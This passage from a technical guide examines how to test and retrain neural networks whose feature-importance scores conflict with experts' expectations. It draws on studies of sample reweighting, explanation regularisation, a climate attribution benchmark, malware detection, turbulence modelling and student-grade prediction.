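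Fröhlich and colleagues change the samples instead. Their method, losaw, weights each case so that one chosen input becomes roughly independent of the others. The ideal weight is

w = P(x_p) / P(x_p | x_−p)

where x_p is the value of the chosen input and x_−p contains the values of the others. Unusual combinations get more weight. At every training step, the algorithm measures the network's mean absolute gradients, picks an input with a probability proportional to its score, estimates the weights for that input, and draws the next batch of cases accordingly. A minimum effective sample size prevents a few cases from dominating.

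The comparison of losaw with ordinary training used three functions of 1,000 correlated inputs, seven of which affected the label. Noise made up half the label's variance. The lead in the last column is the lowest importance score among the inputs that affected the label minus the highest among the others, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Target function | Training | R², correlated inputs | R², independent inputs | Lead of used inputs |
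|---|---|---|---|---|
| sum of inputs | ordinary | 0.451 | 0.409 | 0.193 |
| sum of inputs | losaw | 0.439 | 0.399 | 0.213 |
| sum of thresholds | ordinary | 0.452 | 0.106 | 0.293 |
| sum of thresholds | losaw | 0.441 | 0.068 | 0.313 |
| products of thresholds | ordinary | 0.355 | 0.128 | 0.009 |
| products of thresholds | losaw | 0.366 | 0.138 | 0.064 |

The lead grew for all three functions, but predictions on independent inputs improved only for the third. They should have improved more consistently if the networks had greatly reduced their reliance on stand-ins. Fröhlich and colleagues suggest that the lack of tuning may explain some of the losses in accuracy.

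Weighting cannot separate inputs that are exact copies of each other, because the data contain no case in which they differ. A designer with a hand-written target function can create such cases, so losaw is mainly useful when the inputs come from real records.

### When only the score improves

A network trained to produce the expected importance scores may do so without changing what it relies on. Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024), in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, tested this with classifiers that labelled film reviews as positive or negative. During training, they penalised differences between the words that one attribution method highlighted and the words that human annotators had marked as justifying the label. They then applied other attribution methods that had not been used in training.

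The table shows the percentage chance that a justifying word scored higher than another word. Attention describes how the network's last layer combines the words, while rollout combines the attention of all layers. ALTI and DecompX also trace influence through the whole network, and the researchers used them only for checking. The last column shows F1, a measure of classification accuracy.

| Training | Attention | Rollout | ALTI | DecompX | F1 |
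|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no guidance | 35.6 | 27.9 | 59.0 | 58.5 | 93.0 |
| guided by attention | 78.6 | 27.9 | 64.5 | 58.4 | 93.6 |
| guided by attention, low penalty required | 87.6 | 28.2 | 68.3 | 57.6 | 93.4 |
| guided by rollout, low penalty required | 63.2 | 89.1 | 87.9 | 76.9 | 90.8 |

Guidance by attention more than doubled the attention score but hardly changed the DecompX score. The network's last layer had changed, but its earlier layers still used other words. Guidance by rollout changed the results of the other methods only when the researchers forced the penalty to be low, and it reduced accuracy. Forcing a low penalty with a third method, input times gradient, cut F1 from 91 to 76 on a different set of film reviews.

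Better accuracy on new kinds of data does not show that retraining changed what the network relies on either. Guidance by attention slightly improved that accuracy, although the other methods showed little change in reliance. *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization* (2019) found something similar using images in which experts had marked the relevant area. Training networks to ignore the rest of the image improved their performance on shifted data, but the gains did not closely follow the improvement in the attribution maps. A tester can therefore use the control from Erion and colleagues and train another network with a randomly chosen mask. If that network improves as much, the expert's knowledge is not the reason for the gain.

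Gradient penalties can also fail, because training measures the gradient only at the training cases. *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (2023) shows that a model's gradient with respect to an irrelevant input can be zero at every training case while the model still responds to that input between those cases. According to its analysis, a gradient penalty prevents this only if the model is sufficiently smooth, which may reduce accuracy. The paper recommends limiting how much the output can change over a range of values of the irrelevant inputs, though this becomes less effective when there are many such inputs.

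In the low region of the working function, a network could, in an extreme case, approximate 2·X3 with a fine staircase that is flat at every training case and steep between them. The penalty on X3 would be zero, although the network still depended on X3. On enough fresh cases, the mean absolute gradient would return to about 2, because some would fall on the steep parts. Shuffling X3 within the region would reveal the dependence more reliably, because the average squared change in the prediction would be about 2.67, the same as for 2·X3 itself.

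Interventions are still needed with more sophisticated scores. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) proves that attribution methods that are complete and linear can fail to show whether a model responds to changes in a feature. Complete means that the scores add up to the output's difference from a baseline, and linear means that the scores for a sum of models are the sums of their scores. Expected gradients have both properties. In the working function, when X3 = 0 and X6 = 0.3, the expected-gradients score for X3 is zero, although raising X3 by 0.1 raises the output by 0.2.

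The tester should keep at least one importance method out of training, apply it to new cases, and alter the inputs directly to see whether the predictions change. For a network trained with a gradient penalty, shuffling a feature's values and comparing the results with the network's original predictions meets these conditions. Fel and colleagues found a related pattern inside networks. When training could directly alter a concept detector's readings, the original detector became much less reliable, but new detectors fitted after training could usually find the concept again.

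### When the prior is wrong

None of these checks can make up for a wrong prior. Kancheti and colleagues assume that the expert's curve is correct and leave its validation to others. Ross and colleagues use a soft penalty because experts' masks may be imprecise, so strong evidence in the data can still outweigh them. Even a valid preference can reduce accuracy, as when Ross and colleagues penalised the corner rule in their colour images. That rule was correct, and accuracy stayed lower until the network had enough examples to learn the other rule.

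The penalty strengths need not be exact. *Causal Effect Regularization* (2023) considers a classifier that can combine a causal feature with a spurious one. It proves that the classifier's loss is lower when it uses the causal feature alone, provided the penalty on the spurious feature is sufficiently larger than the penalty on the causal one. This guarantee does not hold if the expert penalizes the causal feature more.

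*Where Not to Learn* (2026) is similarly cautious about expert feedback. It penalizes disagreement with human annotations, but describes the annotations as weak and possibly incomplete guidance, and warns that overlap with them does not establish what causes the model's output. *Hybrid Attribution Priors for Explainable and Robust Model Training* (2025) trains small text classifiers to match word-level priors using integrated gradients, the single-reference method that expected gradients extend. In explanatory interactive learning, users correct the model's explanations as well as its labels. *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning for Bias Mitigation in Visual Gender Classification* (2026) applies this approach to photographs.

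It may help to ask the expert a narrower question than whether the network looks right, such as whether X3 should matter in the working function when X6 is −0.8. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) describes a study of a similar approach, in which people demonstrate a task to a robot without guidance, after watching the robot's attempt, or after an explanation that names the features the robot has not learned properly. The hypothesis is that the explanation makes correction less demanding.

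The expert's impression of the retrained network is weaker evidence than the measurements. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (2026) reports that people who gave more interactive feedback to an object-detection system judged it more negatively. Other studies, however, found that giving feedback increased trust. An expert who helped correct the network should therefore compare the old and new versions without knowing which is which.

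### When to stop, and what to record

The tester should fix a stopping rule before the first attempt at retraining:

1. Do not retrain until the attribution method has returned the true ranking for the target function.
2. Change one thing at a time, starting with the data. Add a penalty only if its value for the target function is close to zero.
3. Stop and accept the network when it meets the original pass mark on fresh cases, using an importance method that played no part in training.
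4. Stop and reject it after a fixed number of attempts, such as three, or when a penalty strong enough to correct the ranking pushes the error in any region past the limit.

The limit on attempts matters because repeated testing gives a poor procedure more chances to pass. If the tester tries five procedures that each have a 7% chance of passing, as in the earlier example, the chance that at least one passes is about 30%. Each attempt also needs new test cases, because the tester chose the latest change after seeing the results on the old ones.

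| Record | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| cause | the suspected cause and the check that pointed to it | the result of the same check |
| change | the data, network size, training time, penalty and λ to be used | any departure from the plan |
| error | the error in each region | the error in each region, on new cases |
| ranking | scores from the method used in training and from another method | scores from both methods |
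| interventions | how far predictions move when each unused input is redrawn, by region | the same, on new cases |
| runs | the number of random starts and every result | every result, including failed runs |

If the error rises in a region where the ranking improves, the tester should check the prior and the penalty's mask before increasing λ. If the predictions still change when X3 is redrawn in the low region, the network still relies on X3 there and has not passed, even if the score used in training has improved.

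## Applying the test to networks trained on real data

Passing the test with a network trained on a hand-written function supports the architecture, the training procedure and the importance method under the conditions that the designer simulated. The network that people will use has different weights, learned from the labels in real data, so the pass does not show which inputs that network relies on.

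A failure on the test carries over to real data more easily than a success. If a procedure cannot tell X1 from X3 when the six inputs are independent and there is no noise, it will probably do no better on hospital records, unless the real relation is simpler than the working function.

### Bringing the simulation closer to the real data

The designer can keep the real inputs and replace only the labels, as Ellinson and colleagues did with the credit-card records. These labels depend only on columns in the dataset, whereas a real outcome may depend on something nobody recorded. The designer can imitate this by hiding an input from the network. If the network never receives X6 but X5 is nearly a copy of it, X5 is the best available substitute, so an accurate network will use it as the switch even though the true ranking puts X5 last.

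Sample size matters because unused inputs correlate with the label by chance. With 20 unused inputs, the largest chance correlation is typically about 0.12 for 300 training cases and about 0.002 for a million. An input with a true correlation of 0.1 is therefore easy to misrank with 300 cases, even if it was easy to rank correctly with a million. The tester should train on the same number of cases as the real dataset contains, even though the function could label far more.

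The working function's labels should also be as noisy as the real ones. Suppose the best model of the real data explains 60% of the label's variance. Adding noise with a variance of 1.78 to the working function's labels limits any network to the same 60%. The real model may have missed part of the pattern, in which case this is too much noise, so the tester should also try less. Within the regions, the limit becomes 76% where X6 is low and 48% elsewhere, because the second formula's output varies less. No network could then explain 95% of the variance in the noisy labels, but the tester can still score a network's predictions against the noise-free labels.

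The designer should also write several plausible target functions, including some that contradict the expert, and check that the measured ranking follows each of them. If the only function were written to match the expert, a procedure that always returned the expert's ranking would pass the test regardless of the data.

The results also show how strongly agreement on real data supports the expert's ranking. Suppose the procedure returns that ranking in 95% of runs when the target function agrees with the expert, and in 10% when it does not. Agreement on real data then raises the odds that the ranking is right by a factor of 9.5. If the 10% were 60%, the factor would be only 1.6. Both calculations assume that the real relation resembles one of the target functions, which no simulation can establish.

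### The climate benchmark

For their climate benchmark, which dates from 2021 and appeared in a journal in 2022, Mamalakis and colleagues drew a million maps of monthly sea surface temperature from a multivariate normal distribution. The distribution has the correlations found in real observations, so warm water at one point usually comes with warm water nearby. Each map uses a 10° by 10° grid and gives temperatures as departures from the seasonal average.

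The label is a sum of one local function per grid point:

F(X) = C₁(X₁) + C₂(X₂) + … + C₄₅₈(X₄₅₈)

Each local function consists of six straight segments joined at five break points. One break point is always at zero, where the function equals zero. The researchers drew the slopes at random but with the observed spatial correlations, so neighbouring points have similar functions. Because the slope can change at zero, warming and cooling of the same size can have unequal effects, as El Niño and La Niña do on the real climate. Point i contributes exactly C_i(x_i) to a label, compared with an average map.

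The network had six hidden layers, shrinking from 512 ReLU units to 16. It explained just over 99% of the variance in 100,000 held-out maps, compared with 65% for a linear regression. For every held-out map, the researchers correlated each method's scores with the true contributions of the grid points.

| Method | Score for each grid point | Average correlation with the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | slope of the output | about 0 |
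| Smooth gradient | average slope over noisy copies of the map | about 0 |
| Input × gradient | slope times the temperature departure | about 0.8 |
| Integrated gradients | average slope along a line from the zero map, times the departure | about 0.8 |
| Occlusion | change in output after setting the point to zero | about 0.8 |
| LRPz | share of the prediction, passed back layer by layer | about 0.8 |

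The two gradient methods scored near zero because they measure slope, which can stay the same while the contribution changes sign between warm and cold water. Mamalakis and colleagues still consider gradients suitable for measuring sensitivity.

A variant of LRP that passes back only positive signals did worse than LRPz. The variant gives every point the sign of the prediction, and in one example it marked the whole Atlantic as raising the label, although the Atlantic lowered it. Deep Taylor decomposition gave similar results and does not work for negative predictions.

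Some of the agreement among the four best methods is expected, since input × gradient and LRPz are equivalent in a ReLU network. The figure of 0.8 is more informative, because integrated gradients and occlusion would return the true contributions exactly if applied to the target function itself. Their shortfall must therefore come from differences between the network and the function, even though the network explained 99% of the variance.

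When neighbouring inputs are correlated, a network can predict the label accurately but weight the inputs incorrectly. Suppose the label is A + B, where A and B each have a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.9. A network that computes 1.3·A + 0.7·B explains 99.5% of the label's variance but gives A almost twice the weight of B. Experts reading a map of importance scores should therefore trust the broad patterns more than the ranking of neighbouring points.

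The benchmark is of little use for judging a network trained on a real climate record, because its million monthly maps would take more than 83,000 years to observe and its simulated labels contain no noise. For a 150-year record, the tester would have to train on 1,800 synthetic maps and measure how far the correlation with the truth falls below 0.8. The linear regression gives some idea of the effect of a poorer fit, since its input × gradient scores had an average correlation of only about 0.55 with the truth.

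Mamalakis and colleagues also warn that the four best methods may do worse when features interact, as they do in any function with a switch. They point to another of their studies, from 2022, which uses convolutional networks. They planned to extend the benchmark to recurrent networks and to local functions derived from differential equations.

### Malware detection and domain-chosen fields

When the true function is unknown, researchers can only compare a network with what specialists consider relevant. Raff, Sylvester and Nicholas (2017), in *Learning the PE Header, Malware Detection with Minimal Domain Knowledge*, trained networks to recognise malicious Windows programs from 328 bytes of each file's header, which describes how to load the program. For comparison, they trained tree ensembles on 115 features that a specialist software library extracts from the same bytes.

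One of the networks, an LSTM, reads the bytes in order and uses attention weights to combine what it has read. The 70 bytes with the most attention overlapped with nine of the ten fields that mattered most to one of the tree ensembles. They missed only the size of the export table, which the ensemble ranked fourth. Raff and colleagues took this as a sign that the network had learned reasonable features.

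The overlap of nine fields out of ten is weaker evidence than it appears. Most of the fields cover several bytes, so 70 bytes chosen at random would fall in about six of the ten fields on average, and in nine or more about 2% of the time. Specialists chose the fields, but the tree ensemble ranked them, so the study compared two models and did not test an expert's ranking. The film-review experiments also showed that attention is an uncertain guide to which inputs a network relies on.

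The result also concerns only the LSTM, which was less accurate than a dense network on every test set, with 84.2% against 90.8% on one of them. The dense network has no attention weights to inspect. Raff and colleagues expected it to have learned similar features but did not check. The dense network was also 3 to 4 percentage points more accurate than the tree ensemble that used the specialists' fields. The extra accuracy could come from useful patterns that the fields miss or from accidental ones, and the study does not show which.

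### Turbulence and a change of flow type

Feature importance can also change with the physical situation. In *Progressive Mixture-of-Experts with autoencoder routing for continual RANS turbulence modelling*, Ji, Luo and colleagues (January 2026) describe each point in a flow by seven features from a baseline simulation that needs little computation. In an analysis of four flow types, they trained networks to compress and reconstruct these features, then computed each feature's permutation importance from the reconstruction error.

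| Flow | Most important features |
|---|---|
| Wake behind an aerofoil | rotation relative to strain, vorticity, pressure |
| Channel | eddy viscosity, distance to the wall, angle between the velocity and its gradient |
| Periodic hills | eddy viscosity, rotation relative to strain, pressure, the same angle |
| Square duct | eddy viscosity, distance to the wall, the same angle |

Flow type acts like a switch feature here, but the rankings show which features matter for reconstructing the inputs, not for predicting turbulence. The method compares the network's reconstruction of the shuffled features with the original features. If a network copied its inputs perfectly, the method would therefore rank them only by how much they vary in that flow.

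In the square duct case, an expert can be right about the physics and still disagree with the network. Vortices form in the corners of such a duct, so a specialist might expect rotation and pressure to matter, but both scored low. Ji and colleagues explain that the baseline simulation does not represent these effects properly, so features computed from it contain little information about them. Retraining the network could not restore that information. One could test this explanation by computing the same features from a detailed simulation, which does contain the vortices, and repeating the analysis.

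Ji and colleagues found a physical reason for each ranking after seeing the results. If rotation had scored high in the duct, the corner vortices would have explained that too. A correct prediction written down beforehand would have been stronger evidence, because it could have turned out wrong.

### Student grades and the 26.9% gain

Qiang, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Explainable AI in education*, report that aligning a network with educational knowledge raised its accuracy by 26.9%. The study, published in *Scientific Reports* as an unedited early version, used 30 features, such as study time and parents' education, to predict the final mathematics grades of 395 Portuguese secondary-school students on a 20-point scale. The researchers trained on 276 students, tested on the other 119, and classed the predicted grades as fail, good or excellent.

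The expectations came from a review of published research, not from a panel of experts. Where the network's Shapley-based importance scores conflicted with the review, the researchers added a penalty to the training loss to raise the importance of some features and lower that of others. Accuracy then rose from 37.8% to 64.7%.

Most of that gain reflects the original network's very poor performance. Its root-mean-square error was 10.44 points. Predicting a grade of 10 for every student would have done better, because it could never be wrong by more than 10 points. The network correctly identified 44 failing students, one good student and no excellent ones, which suggests that it labelled almost everyone as failing. All six conventional models in the study beat it, with accuracies from 43.6% to 56.3%.

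The aligned network classified 77 of the 119 test students correctly, compared with 67 for the best of those models. The margin of error on the aligned network's accuracy is about 9 percentage points in either direction, and the main comparison used a single random seed. The aligned network also recognised fewer of the failing students, 24 compared with 44, which matters if a school wants to find those who need help.

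The original network's disagreement with educational research is therefore weak evidence about education. Its errors suggest that its predictions were far too low for nearly everyone, and longer training or a better starting value for the output might have fixed that without any educational knowledge. Randomly assigning the features to the "raise" and "lower" groups, in a control like Erion and colleagues', would show how much that knowledge contributed.

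The alignment moved study time from 13th place to first, as the penalty was meant to do, but an effect could still have the wrong direction. The review linked nursery school with better results later, yet the aligned network associated it with lower grades. Qiang and colleagues accepted this finding and suggested that children in nursery school may have less contact with their parents.

### When the network and the experts disagree

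If a well-fitted network's feature importances still differ from the experts' expectations after the tester has ruled out measurement errors, the network may be relying on a quirk of the data, or it may have picked up a real relationship that the experts missed. Which is more likely depends partly on the evidence behind the expectation. Qiang and colleagues expected a student's sex to matter little, partly because a meta-analysis covering almost 1.3 million people found a difference of only 0.05 standard deviations. A network trained on 276 students is a weak reason to doubt that, although these schools could differ from the average. Some of their evidence about romantic relationships was much weaker, including a survey of 200 students at one Nigerian university. The tester should record how strong the evidence is for each expectation, so that a mismatch with a weakly supported one does not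 automatically count against the network.

Researchers should also record where experts disagree. Qiang and colleagues lowered the importance of features on which earlier studies strongly contradicted one another. But contradictory findings mean that a feature's importance is unknown, and it may vary between groups of students. Experts are most likely to learn something new from a network about these features.

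Testing on data from another source can expose accidents in how the first dataset was collected. Raff and colleagues trained tree ensembles on a public malware collection and on harmless files that came almost entirely from Microsoft Windows. The ensembles classified more than 99% of new files from those sources correctly, but only about 70% of files from an industry partner, where guessing gives 50%. The researchers concluded that the models had learned peculiarities of Microsoft's files, even though specialists had approved every field the models used.

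Lower accuracy on data from another source can also have a less serious cause, a misplaced classification threshold. At its worst stage of training, Raff and colleagues' dense network classified only 54.1% of files from a new source correctly, but it reached 93.3% after they recalibrated its output with 20 labelled files. The network had ranked the files well, but its threshold was in the wrong place. The AUC does not depend on the threshold, so it helps to distinguish this problem from poor ranking. For the tree ensembles, the AUC itself fell from 0.999 to about 0.73, so moving the threshold could not have solved the problem.

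Success on new data does not prove a discovery either. The link between asthma and survival would appear at every hospital that treats asthma patients more intensively. Distinguishing this pattern from a protective effect of asthma requires an intervention, or at least records of similar patients who received different care. Changing an input to the network shows only what the network responds to. If the predicted grade rises when the tester increases a student's study time, the network uses study time. To find out whether more study would raise actual grades, a school could offer supervised study to a randomly chosen group.

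How much it matters whether a pattern is causal depends on how people will use the predictions. A pattern that is not causal can still be a useful discovery if the network only forecasts and conditions stay the same. It is not useful if decisions based on the predictions would change the conditions that produced it, as they would change patients' care in the pneumonia case.

A second panel of experts can show whether the first was mistaken or held one of several reasonable views. Its members should write down their own ranking before seeing the network's, then compare the network's ranking with the first panel's without knowing which is which. If they prefer the network's, they should name a mechanism that would explain it and a new prediction that follows from that mechanism, because a plausible story is too easy to find, as the nursery-school result showed.

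The agreement between the panels also sets a realistic standard for the network. If the panels' rankings have a Spearman coefficient of 0.6 with each other, a network that scores 0.6 against the first panel agrees with it as well as the second panel does. If the pass mark were 0.8, the second panel would fail too.
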